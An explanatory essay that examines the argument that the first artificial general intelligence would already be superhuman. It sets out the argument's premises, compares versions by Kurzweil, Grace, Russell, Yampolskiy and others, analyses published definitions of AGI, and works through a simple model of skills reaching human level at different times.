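# Would the First Artificial General Intelligence Be Superhuman? The Argument and Its Premises

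## What does the argument say, and what do its terms mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do the full range of human cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about where the threshold lies, and many use "AGI" and "human-level AI" interchangeably. A well-known argument holds that "human-level AI" is misleading because the first AGI would already be far better than people at many tasks.

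The argument starts from the fact that computers already multiply numbers and store and recall information far better than any person. An AI system would keep these advantages as it acquired the human abilities it still lacks. An AI with every human skill would therefore still surpass people at these tasks, so no machine would ever be merely as good as a person.

*Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) illustrates the point with an imaginary product test. A tester asks a technology company's new AI to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number, and it fails at both. The makers explain that they have built a human-level AI, and most people cannot do these things. The scene is absurd because any pocket calculator returns 289,421 at once. On this view, engineers who wanted a machine with human arithmetic would have to hold back an ability that computers have had from the start.

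### The terms

A narrow AI system does one kind of task. Examples include chess engines and AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Such systems often outperform people at that task but are useless for others.

Definitions of AGI vary in whom the system has to match and on how many tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines AGI as a system that performs at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the system with a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, following a theory that psychologists derived from about a century of ability tests. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and only a system that scores 100% is AGI. GPT-5, OpenAI's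 leading model of 2025, scored 57%.

Some definitions set a much higher bar. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* reserves "full" AGI for a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, and says that no human has this kind of intelligence. Forecasters often prefer economic tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several, including whether a system can do most economically valuable work and whether it can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. So "the first AGI" refers to a different machine under each definition, and a median person is much easier to exceed than a panel of experts.

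"Human-level AI" has further ambiguities. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, asks in its reference page *Human-Level AI* (2014) whether a machine that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year is human-level, or whether it must also cost no more than a human. It is also unclear how good the work has to be. If machines replaced every hairdresser while giving slightly worse haircuts very cheaply, people could reasonably disagree about whether the machines were human-level.

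The most important ambiguity is what counts as AGI. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence Reading Group* (2014) distinguishes two thresholds. Under the all-skills threshold, a system is AGI only when it is at least as good as a person at every skill on some list. Under the competitive threshold, it is AGI once its strengths make up for its weaknesses well enough for it to compete with a person. Grace adopts the all-skills threshold, which makes the argument simplest.

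Nearly everyone ranks superintelligence above AGI. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word for an intellect that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". Genewein and colleagues set a more demanding and more concrete standard for what they call artificial superintelligence (ASI). An ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and would do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The standard limits the experts to 2010 technology because, with unlimited technology, they could in principle build an ASI first and let it solve the problem.

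### Three conclusions

The sentence "the first AGI would be superhuman" can mean three things. The weakest reading is that the system would be superhuman at some tasks, meaning better than the best people at those tasks. A stronger reading is that it would be superhuman overall, meaning that the system as a whole would surpass people. The strongest is that it would be superintelligent, meaning that it would surpass people by a wide margin in virtually every domain.

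A calculator shows that the weakest claim can be true while the other two are false. AI Myths' *superintelligence is coming soon*, a page critical of talk about superintelligence, points out that a basic calculator far exceeds any human benchmark for arithmetic. If "superintelligent" meant only "better than humans at something", calculators would have counted as superintelligent for decades. But a calculator cannot read a letter or plan a journey, so nobody would say it surpasses people overall.

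Being superhuman overall also differs from being superintelligent. A system that worked at the level of a good specialist in every field, and never above it, would have a range that no individual has, though some person could match it at any single task. Genewein and colleagues place such a machine between their AGI and their ASI. Keep the Future Human uses "full" AGI as a synonym for superhuman general-purpose AI and reserves "superintelligence" for something beyond that.

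Many texts treat these claims as one. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) criticizes the literature for often using "AGI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mostly treats "superhuman" and "superintelligent" as equivalent, according to the page *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* in its online companion. The book does distinguish them later, in a takeover scenario where the AIs begin only slightly smarter than people. Yampolskiy goes further and equates AGI with superintelligence, because he defines AGI as a system able to learn anything that can be learned, which is far more than any human can learn.

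Genewein and colleagues assert only the weakest conclusion, that "the first AGI will already be superhuman on many tasks". They reason that current models are already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. Most of their report addresses the separate question of whether and how such a system would lead to ASI.

### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

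1. AGI requires at least human level at every skill.
2. Skills reach that level at different times.
3. The general system inherits the superhuman skills of narrow ones.
4. Progress does not stop at the human level.
5. Superiority in many parts adds up to superiority overall.

Under Premise 1, the all-skills threshold, a system is not AGI until its last lagging ability has caught up, so the slowest skill to develop determines when AGI arrives. The scoring by Hendrycks and colleagues has this form because each ability can contribute at most 10% of the score, so excelling at one cannot offset a gap in another.

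Premise 2 concerns a system's skill profile, which is its level at each of many skills compared with people. GPT-5's profile in the same assessment has the kind of unevenness the premise describes, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) endorses the premise for a different purpose. It argues that AGI has no clear finish line because capabilities "will not emerge simultaneously", and recommends that policymakers watch particular dangerous abilities instead. It says an AI could be a national security concern and still fall short of AGI because it cannot fold clothes.

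Without premise 4, premises 1 and 2 do not imply that the first AGI would be superhuman at anything. Suppose a line of AI systems reaches the human level in mathematics six years before it does so in long-term memory. The line produces an AGI only once it has reached that level in both. If its mathematics kept improving during those six years, the first AGI is well above the human level in mathematics, and this excess is its surplus in that skill. If its mathematics stopped improving at the human level, there is no surplus, and the first AGI has only human-level abilities.

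Premise 3, the inheritance premise, adds surpluses from other systems to the argument. AlphaFold and a chess engine are separate programs, so their abilities are relevant only if the first AGI has them too. It might learn the skills itself or run the programs as tools. Yampolskiy makes inheritance part of the definition of AGI by describing a true AGI as a superset of all possible narrow AIs.

Together, these four premises are meant to support the weakest conclusion, that the first AGI would be superhuman at some tasks, perhaps a great many. Premise 5 extends this to superhuman overall, which depends on how one combines separate skills. Yampolskiy averages them. He notes that the machines of 2020 could between them translate hundreds of languages and win most games. He argues that a single agent with all such abilities would on average outperform any person across all possible problem domains,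 though perhaps not humanity as a whole.

None of the five premises specifies how large a surplus is. To conclude that the first AGI would be superintelligent, one has to add the premise that the surpluses are large and extend to virtually every domain.

### Speed, memory and copying

A separate argument often accompanies the five premises. According to this argument, even a machine whose skills exactly matched a person's would have advantages over people because it is a program on a computer. Genewein and colleagues list several. More computing power can make such a system think faster or pursue more lines of thought at once. It can take in several books in seconds and hold far more in working memory than a person can. Its operators can copy its code and everything it has learned without loss, whereas a human expert has to pass on knowledge through years of teaching. The footnotes to Keep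 the Future Human's chapter add that such a machine would not tire, and that developers can transfer whole sets of skills between neural networks by merging their knowledge.

Whether such advantages make a system superhuman depends partly on how the terms are defined. In *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of the prospect of machines more intelligent than people, Chalmers (2010) treats speed and intelligence as independent, so a mind that only runs faster has not become more intelligent. It could still finish a year's work in a week, which on many tasks is better than the best people can do.

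### The difference from the intelligence explosion

Readers often meet the idea of superhuman AI through another argument, from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. As Chalmers explains, humans designed the first such machine, and it is a better designer than they are, so it can design a machine more intelligent than itself. Its successor can do the same. If every machine does so, the result is a rapid series of ever more intelligent machines, which Good called an intelligence explosion.

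The two arguments differ in where the superiority comes from and when it appears. In an intelligence explosion, machines become increasingly intelligent after the first one arrives, by improving AI design themselves. In the argument from uneven skills, the first AGI is superhuman on arrival because of what its human builders and their predecessors had already achieved. If the builders kept it from altering itself or designing a successor, there would be no explosion, but the system would still multiply numbers as well as a computer does.

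An intelligence explosion can also start from machines that are no better than humans. Chalmers describes a variant called the "speed explosion" and quotes a version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. In it, computing speed doubles with every two years of research, as the researchers themselves experience time. Once AIs equal to humans do the research, the first doubling takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The intervals add up to four years, by which point speed has in theory grown without limit, though physical law would stop the growth before then.

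Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He expects AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. Good's reasoning supports the step from AI+ to AI++. The argument from uneven skills, when it concludes that the first AGI would be superhuman overall, concerns the earlier step, from AI to AI+, and amounts to the claim that there would be no interval between them. Chalmers assumes for simplicity that a single measure of intelligence can rank every system, so his terms cannot describe a machine that is superhuman in some respects and weak in others.

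The arguments are separate, so an objection to one may not affect the other. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that the claim that self-improving agents would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth. His objection concerns how fast such agents would improve once they exist. Someone could accept it in full and still expect the first AGI to be superhuman at arithmetic or many other things.

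## Who has made the argument, and on what grounds?

No author states all five premises together. The best-known versions come from Ray Kurzweil, Katja Grace, Stuart Russell, Roman Yampolskiy and Anthony Aguirre, who give quite different grounds. Some describe a machine that overtakes people soon after matching them, which is different from claiming that it would be ahead from the start.

### Computing power and copying

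The inventor Ray Kurzweil published an early version of the argument in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999. He began with the uneven abilities of the computers of the day, which already outperformed people at chess, diagnosing certain medical conditions and guiding cruise missiles, but could not describe the objects on a crowded kitchen table or tie a pair of shoelaces. Kurzweil attributed part of the gap to hardware. The most advanced computers were about a million times simpler than the human brain, and their speed was doubling every twelve months. A million is roughly twenty doublings, so he expected computers to match the brain's memory and speed by around 2020. He acknowledged that the factor of a million might be off by one or two orders of magnitude, but at that rate even a hundredfold error moves the date by less than seven years.

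A reviewer in The New York Review of Books described the book as an extended reflection on Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and asked why more computing power should automatically produce more intelligence. Kurzweil wrote in *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008) that processing power is necessary but not sufficient, and that software matters more. He expected engineers to learn to write that software by reverse-engineering the brain, and to have largely mastered it by 2029, when an average personal computer would equal 1,000 brains. On his dates, hardware passes the human level about nine years before software does, so the first machine with human-like software would have far more computing power than a brain.

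The article instead bases its case for superiority on machines' ability to copy what they learn. Once computers reach a human level of intelligence, Kurzweil wrote, they "will necessarily soar past it". A person who learns French cannot download it to a friend, because nobody can quickly transfer the intricate patterns of connections between brain cells that make up that learning. Machines could share what they learn with billions of other machines at once, and would eventually master all human knowledge as well as their own.

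This is mainly an argument about range. If one machine learns French and another learns chemistry, copying can give each machine both skills, though it does not improve the French. After enough exchanges, every machine has more knowledge than any person. Kurzweil's wording allows for a time, however short, when machines only match humans. His version relies on premise 4, that progress does not stop at the human level, and concludes that machines would become superhuman overall soon after reaching that level.

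### Skills that develop at different rates

Grace's very short argument in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (2015) is the closest to the five premises. She reasons that if an AI's skills develop independently and at different rates, many of them will be far past the human level by the time it has "the full kit of human skills". A human-level AI built in 2015, for example, would have been much better than people at arithmetic. She thinks the term "human-level" is misleading because it suggests a machine that competes with people on an even footing, when the actual machine would be what people usually think of as "extremely superhuman". She had made the same point in 2014 for the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, with a drawing captioned as an example of how the first human-level AI "may surpass humans in many ways".

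The argument doesn't require skills to improve independently. Skills that improve together can still reach the human level years apart if some start further back. But linked progress might narrow these gaps, and the earlier skills would then be less far above the human level when the last one reaches it.

Yampolskiy quotes an older image from the roboticist Hans Moravec that shows the same thing with all skills improving in step. Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Rising water represents the performance of computers. When it covers the last peak, the lowlands are deep underwater, and that depth corresponds to the surplus. The water is at the same level everywhere, so the unevenness comes entirely from people,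 who are good at what mattered for survival and poor at much else.

Grace's step from "far past human level at many skills" to "extremely superhuman" depends mostly on the all-skills threshold, though it resembles premise 5. A machine that is at least as good as a person at everything, and much better at some things, is better overall however one weights the skills. But it matters which person the machine is compared with, because a machine that matched a typical adult at everything could still lose to a specialist in the specialist's own field.

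The reading-group post also explains why Grace prefers this threshold to the competitive one. Companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, so a microscope might count as superhuman if judged by economic value. A machine as valuable as a person need not have the traits that make AI interesting, such as agency or a tendency to drive people out of work. With Grace's preferred threshold, however, predictions about human-level AI may come true before any machine technically qualifies, as the post acknowledges.

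AI Impacts states the conclusion more cautiously on its reference page on human-level AI, where it writes that in practice the first human-level system is "likely to be superhuman". On the same page, it defines a superhuman system as one meaningfully more capable than a human-level system. The two statements are consistent only if "human-level" means at least as capable as a human in the first and equally capable in the second, which is the confusion Grace complains of.

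### Reading everything

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the leading AI textbook, reached a similar conclusion by considering one ability, reading. In an interview with Martin Ford, published as the chapter *Stuart J. Russell* in *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), he calls it "very unlikely" that machines will ever be comparable to people in this respect. As soon as a machine can read, he argues, it can read all the books ever written, while no person can read more than a tiny fraction of them. An AGI that got past a kindergarten reading level would therefore "shoot beyond anything that any human being has ever done".

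In Grace's version, the surplus builds up while the slowest skill catches up, whereas Russell's consists of speed and storage that computers already have but cannot yet apply to books because they do not understand them. Some comprehension is enough to use them, so a machine could overtake people in breadth of knowledge while still reading worse than an adult. Russell's argument does not need the all-skills threshold or better-than-human comprehension, but it does need a form of premise 3, because the system that understands text must also have the computer's speed and storage.

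Russell's wording also implies that reading more can make up for poor comprehension, which is doubtful. A five-year-old with unlimited time would learn little from a chemistry textbook. Elsewhere in the interview, Russell describes a much higher standard, in which a machine reads such a textbook and then solves exam problems for the right reasons, showing its derivations. In 2018 he considered this one of the breakthroughs still to come. The forecast is more plausible if it assumes that standard instead of kindergarten-level reading, and language models have since provided some evidence about it.

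Russell qualified the claim heavily. He did not expect a single threshold. He thought machines might have superhuman tools for military or corporate strategy before they could understand complex text. He expected the first AGIs to be "very spiky in different directions", and machines might remain fairly stunted in some respects. In his view, an early AGI could not learn everything about how the world works, or control it, by itself, and people would still have to supply much of its knowledge.

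That last point seems inconsistent with a machine that has read every book, but Russell thought other abilities were missing too, including acting over long periods. Typing a paragraph takes tens of millions of signals from the brain to the muscles. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, looks twenty or thirty steps ahead. A robot that looked the same number of steps ahead would be planning only a few milliseconds into the future. People cope by planning in large units, such as flying to Paris tomorrow, and working out the details later. Researchers did not know how to make a machine form such units for itself, so a machine that had read every book might still be unable to plan a week.

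Russell also gave an example that counts against just adding up superior abilities. He said that apes have better short-term memories than people, yet people dominate them because human decision-making matters more in the real world. By the same reasoning, a machine could beat people at a long list of tasks without surpassing them overall. Russell's own conclusion, that machines will far exceed people along various important dimensions, is the weakest of the three.

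### Combining existing programs

Yampolskiy argued in 2020 that a single agent combining the narrow programs of the time would on average outperform any person, even without new abilities. Yampolskiy reasoned that no person can combine the skills of a surgeon, a translator and a chess master, but one AI agent could in theory hold every existing program. The agent could also do things that no person can, since programs in 2020 could estimate a speaker's face from a voice, extract a password from the sound of typing, and predict from an image of the retina whether someone smokes.

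Yampolskiy compares the agent and the person by averaging their performance over all possible problems. But under the No Free Lunch theorem, any two optimisation algorithms perform equally well on average when every possible problem has equal weight, so neither the agent nor the person would do better. Yampolskiy replies that the theorem does not apply to an agent that can choose among many algorithms. However, a rule for choosing among algorithms is itself an algorithm, so the theorem covers it too.

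He quotes a passage from the AI researcher François Chollet that supports a better reply. Chollet points out that the problems that matter in our universe are not a uniform sample of all possible ones. The average then depends on which problems one includes and how one weights them. Someone who gave most weight to everyday physical and social tasks could easily rank a person above the combined programs of 2020.

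Yampolskiy calls his result "somewhat controversial". It rests almost entirely on premises 3 and 5, and how strong it is as a forecast depends on whether anyone would build the combined agent.

### Higher and lower definitions of AGI

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) reaches the conclusion through his definition of AGI. He argues that "human-level AI" has no clear meaning, because people differ so much in any kind of cognitive work that no single human level exists, and that even if one did, AI would surely be far above it in some respects and well below it in others. He prefers to define AGI by a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. To convey how demanding his standard for "full" AGI is, he suggests imagining the ten most capable people one knows of, merged into one person who speaks 100 languages and works tirelessly for less than the minimum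 wage.

Full AGI is then superhuman overall by definition, but it need not be the first machine that people call AGI. Aguirre's scale has a lower grade, "human-competitive" general-purpose AI, which performs tasks at an average human level and sometimes better. He gives OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 as examples and lists "weak" AGI as a related term. Anyone who counts weak AGI as the first AGI would say it had roughly human abilities when it arrived.

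Surveys of AI researchers in 2016 and 2022 also used a demanding definition. According to AI Impacts, their questions were about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In *The road to superintelligence*, the writer Calum Chace applies the strongest of the three labels, "superintelligence", to any system that can perform every cognitive task an adult human can, which most writers would call AGI. He draws the weakest of the three conclusions, that such a system will "of course" be dramatically superhuman in many respects, such as taking in text, chess and mental arithmetic.

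Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist of Google DeepMind, sets the threshold much lower. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports a scale he described in an interview. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies, and superintelligence goes beyond that. Legg sees a 50 percent chance of minimal AGI by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years later.

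If Legg is right, there will be several years in which a machine is general but cannot match the best human minds at everything. On the strongest versions of the argument, there would be no such period. But even minimal AGI would be more than merely human. To pass Legg's proposed test, a system must complete a suite of all typical human cognitive tasks, and teams of people with full access to it must then fail to find any weak point after months of searching. This is still an all-skills threshold, but it covers only typical human tasks and requires only ordinary human performance.

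A summary of Google DeepMind's interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025) describes current systems as superhuman in language and knowledge but fragile in reasoning, visual understanding and continual learning (the ability to keep learning from experience). When the fragile abilities matched a typical person's, the others would presumably still be far ahead. A more thorough search for weak points would also make a system pass later, giving its strong skills more time to improve. Legg's scale therefore fits the weakest conclusion, which Genewein and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, assert outright, but it conflicts with the claim that the first AGI would be superintelligent.

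### Doubts about the comparison

Some researchers distrust any overall comparison between AI and people because they expect the two to be very different. In an interview excerpted on the blog New Savanna (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether the AIs of 2100 will compare to humans as humans compare to other primates. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, answered that AI systems will be so diverse that the question is not very meaningful. Patel objected that humans are diverse too, yet no chimpanzee can follow an argument that another human might. Patel has a point, since variety within a group does not rule out a gap between groups.

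The comparison is harder when a single system's abilities vary widely. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) take up the philosopher Susan Schneider's term "savant systems" for chatbots that are far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. Schneider remarks that even if developers fixed all the deficits, such a chatbot would have to be "dumbed down" to perform like a normal human. Chilson and Schwitzgebel likewise expect AI systems to acquire a broad range of abilities without ever resembling people overall.

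So far Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree with premise 2, but they draw a different conclusion from it. They deny that intelligence is a single quantity. If it were, a machine whose intelligence rose smoothly would have to pass the human level on the way up, even if its abilities at that moment looked nothing like a person's. One can divide cognition into types of task, weight them and compute a score, but an equally plausible set of weights would give a very different score. On their view, there may be no fact about when a machine with uneven abilities reaches the human level or becomes superhuman overall.

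This counts against Yampolskiy's average but not against Grace's version, because a machine that equals people at everything and beats them at some things scores higher than people under any set of weights. They also argue against Grace that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as AI is built differently from the brain. If so, no system would meet the all-skills threshold. This claim is a forecast and is less secure than the point about weights. Differences in design explain why some tasks are harder for machines than for people, but they do not show that machines will never learn those tasks.

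### The statements compared

The table lists the main premises each version of the argument depends on: the all-skills threshold (1), skills that reach the human level at different times (2), inheritance from existing systems (3), progress beyond the human level (4), and the step from many superior parts to a superior whole (5).

| Author | Grounds | Premises used | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
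| Kurzweil (1999, 2008) | Growing computing power; machines can copy what they learn | 4 | Superhuman overall, soon after parity |
| Grace (2015) | Skills develop at different rates | 1, 2, 4; 3 for arithmetic | Superhuman at many tasks, and so overall |
| Russell, in Ford (2018) | A machine that can read can read everything | 2, 3 | Superhuman at some tasks, stunted at others |
| Yampolskiy (2020) | One agent could combine all narrow programs | 3, 5 | Superhuman overall, on average |
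| Aguirre (2025) | Definition of full AGI | 1, with top experts as the standard | Superhuman overall, by definition |
| Legg, in The Decoder | Minimal AGI needs only typical human abilities | 1, with typical people as the standard | General for years before it matches the best people at everything |
| Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) | Intelligence has no single scale | 2; rejects 5 | Superhuman at some tasks, with no overall ranking |

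## Does the conclusion follow from the definition of AGI?

Part of the conclusion follows from the definition. Under the all-skills threshold, as Grace argued, skills that reach human level early can keep improving while the slowest one catches up. A small model makes this precise and shows which parts of the conclusion the definition guarantees and which depend on how AI develops.

### A model of skills that arrive at different times

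Measure each skill as a multiple of some chosen person's level, so that 1 means human level. Let tᵢ be the year in which AI first reaches 1 at skill i. Under the all-skills threshold, AGI arrives in year T, the latest of these years. The surplus of skill i is its growth between tᵢ and T. If the skill doubles every d years, its level when AGI arrives is

2^((T − tᵢ) / d)

For the last skill to reach the human level, tᵢ equals T, so the exponent is zero and the level is exactly 1. Any skill that reached the human level earlier and kept improving is above 1. The first AGI therefore exceeds the human level in at least one skill, unless all the skills reach that level together or the early ones stop improving there.

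Suppose five skills reach the human level in years 0, 2, 4, 6 and 10, and each doubles relative to people every two years.

| Skill | Reaches human level | Level in year 4 | Level in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Year 0 | 4 | 32 |
| B | Year 2 | 2 | 16 |
| C | Year 4 | 1 | 8 |
| D | Year 6 | 0.5 | 4 |
| E | Year 10 | 0.125 | 1 |

Under the all-skills threshold, AGI arrives in year 10, with four of its five skills far above the human level. If researchers instead declare AGI when the median skill reaches the human level, it arrives in year 4. That machine is better than a person at two skills, equal at one and worse at two, and its weakest skill is at an eighth of the human level. The technology develops the same way in both cases, and only the date when people start calling it AGI differs.

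A competitive threshold can make the date even earlier. If strengths offset weaknesses in a simple average, the five skills average 1 shortly before year 3, when three of them are still below the human level.

The surpluses shrink if the skills arrive closer together. If all five reached the human level within a single year, the earliest skill would have time for only half a doubling and would end up about 1.4 times as good as a person's. The surpluses also shrink if progress slows after the human level. If each doubling then took ten years instead of two, skill A would be at 2 in year 10, not 32. If growth stopped at the human level, every skill would be at 1 and the first AGI would not be superhuman.

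The slowest skill has the opposite effect, because the level of every other skill doubles for each extra two years it takes. If skill E arrived in year 20, skill A would by then be at 1,024. Adding a skill to the list may postpone T but cannot bring it forward, so longer and more demanding lists produce a more superhuman first AGI. But they also make it less certain that any system will ever qualify, since none will if people keep an advantage at even one listed skill, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect them to.

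In the model, skills rise smoothly through the human level, but in practice some may jump past it. In Russell's example, a machine that learns to understand text can immediately read at a computer's speed. Such a skill starts far above 1, so a surplus is possible even if every skill reaches at least the human level on the same day.

### What "32 times human" means

The number has a clear meaning for speed and storage capacity. For example, a machine that reads 32 times as fast as a person needs 15 minutes for a book that takes the person eight hours.

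Most skills have no such unit. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, so no machine can score 32 times as high as a person who gets 95 percent of sums right, although it could make 1/32 as many mistakes. Teaching and legal judgement have no agreed quantity to multiply. Essays are given marks, but a mark of nine does not mean an essay is three times as good as one marked three.

These difficulties do not affect the order of skill levels. Stretching or compressing the scale could turn 32 into 2 or 1,000, but a skill above the human level would stay above it. The model can therefore show that the first AGI would be better than a person at skills A to D, but not that it would be vastly better at a skill unless that skill has a meaningful unit. This limit matters most for the claim that the first AGI would be superintelligent, which requires large surpluses in nearly every domain.

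### The thresholds in published definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that can "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The word "most" makes this a majority rule, like the year-4 definition in the example, except that it weights tasks by economic value. A system could meet this definition and still be far worse than humans at the remaining tasks.

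The word "outperform" in OpenAI's charter builds in some superiority. In a table of AGI definitions in *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence?* (Baum and Villasenor, 2023), only OpenAI's requires a system to do better than people, while the others require only comparable performance. Baum and Villasenor also noted that the most common American jobs that year included cashier, food preparation worker and janitor, and that most of these jobs needed more manual dexterity than robots had. Counting physical work could therefore delay AGI, as the charter defines it, by years.

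OpenAI has also described AGI more simply, in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This definition makes AGI superhuman overall but offers no way to test for it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* If he is right, there is no single answer to what AGI is like on arrival, because the system will change over the years that people disagree about whether it has arrived.

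Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) describes AGI as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks, which is again a majority rule. It then grades general systems by performance. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), "Emerging" systems on this scale are comparable to unskilled people, "Competent" systems reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles, and "Superhuman" systems outperform everyone. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) labels a general system at the top level of its version of the scale "Artificial Superintelligence".

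According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, one of the framework's principles is to focus on the path to AGI instead of a single endpoint. "The first AGI" is therefore ambiguous on this scale. If the lowest level counts, the first AGI was an early chatbot that performed about as well as an unskilled person. If only the top level counts, the first AGI is superintelligent by definition. And because a system only has to reach a level on most tasks, it can qualify for a high one and still have a serious weakness. Suppose that in the worked example the 99th percentile is four times the median. By year 8, three of the five skills have reached that level, so the system qualifies as Virtuoso, while skill E is still at half the human level.

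Hendrycks and colleagues, whose scoring applies the all-skills threshold, say their definition describes human-level AI and does not require the combined knowledge of all well-educated people. They define superintelligence separately, in Bostrom's terms. They also define "Replacement AI" as AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

These distinctions are useful, but the first system to score 100% could still be superhuman. Each ability counts for at most 10% of the score, so performance above the required level adds nothing. A system that just passed in mathematics and one that solved problems no mathematician could solve would both receive 10%. Hendrycks and colleagues define what a system needs to count as AGI, and the worked example shows that the first system to meet such a standard could exceed it in almost every ability.

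### Which human?

A definition also has to specify whom the machine must match. The forum post *Taboo "human-level intelligence"* observes that if human-level means being the best at everything, no human has human-level intelligence. Commenters proposed the median person, or anything from the 10th percentile up. One definition collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires a system to perform all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. The first AGI to meet that standard would be superhuman at every cognitive skill by definition.

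*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, makes the most careful proposal. It divides cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, learning, reasoning and social cognition. Evaluators would give the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. In the paper's examples, a system might fall below the median on at least one faculty, exceed the median on all ten, or reach the 99th percentile on all ten.

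If the ten faculties were independent of one another, only one person in 1,024 would exceed the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share is larger, but most people would still fall short. A machine that met this standard would be more evenly capable than most adults, even though up to half of them could beat it at any one faculty.

Whether a surplus makes a machine superhuman also depends on which person it is measured against, since a superhuman machine must beat the best people. Suppose the levels in the worked example are multiples of a median adult's level, and the best people are four times as good as the median at every skill. Relative to the best people, the year 10 AGI's levels are then 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.25. It is superhuman at three skills, equal to the best people at one, and far behind them at the last. If the best people were 64 times as good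 as the median, the same machine would not be superhuman at any of the five skills.

So if the standard is a typical person, the all-skills threshold alone does not imply even the weakest conclusion, that the first AGI would be superhuman at some tasks. That conclusion also requires the AGI's surplus in at least one skill to be larger than the gap between typical people and the best. This is true of arithmetic, because computers are far faster at it than any person, but the model does not show whether it is true of skills such as teaching or negotiation.

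Requiring AGI to match the best people removes this problem but delays AGI's arrival. In the example, each skill needs two more doublings, so AGI arrives in year 14 instead of year 10. By then its skills range from 4 to 128 times the median adult's level.

| Definition | What the system must do | Compared with | What this implies on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Humans, unspecified | Better than people at most such work, perhaps poor at the rest |
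| Morris and colleagues, "Competent" level | Most tasks | Median skilled adult | Competent at most tasks, perhaps poor at the rest |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | All ten abilities | Well-educated adult | No major gap, and probably large surpluses in early skills |
| Burnell and colleagues, above the median on all ten | All ten faculties | Median adult with secondary education | More evenly capable than most people |
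| Yampolskiy | Learn anything that can be learned | Every other possible agent | Superintelligent by definition |

### Is AGI superintelligent by definition?

Yampolskiy counts an agent as general only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. He argues that humans fail this test because other agents can learn many things that humans cannot. An AGI in this sense, he argues, could achieve all three of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence, which are a faster mind, a large group of minds working together, and a mind that can do what humans cannot. He concludes that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing. He adds that this settles the debate about how quickly AI would go from AGI to superintelligence, in favour of a "hard takeoff, from definitions".

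The first step of this argument is well supported. Yampolskiy quotes a thought experiment from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut one optic nerve and inserted a device that permanently scrambled the order of its fibres. The signals would still carry all the original information, but LeCun says the person would never learn to see as well, even if the operation took place in infancy. The brain's visual system is built to rely on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image. A program that didn't rely on this would learn from the scrambled image exactly as easily as from the original.

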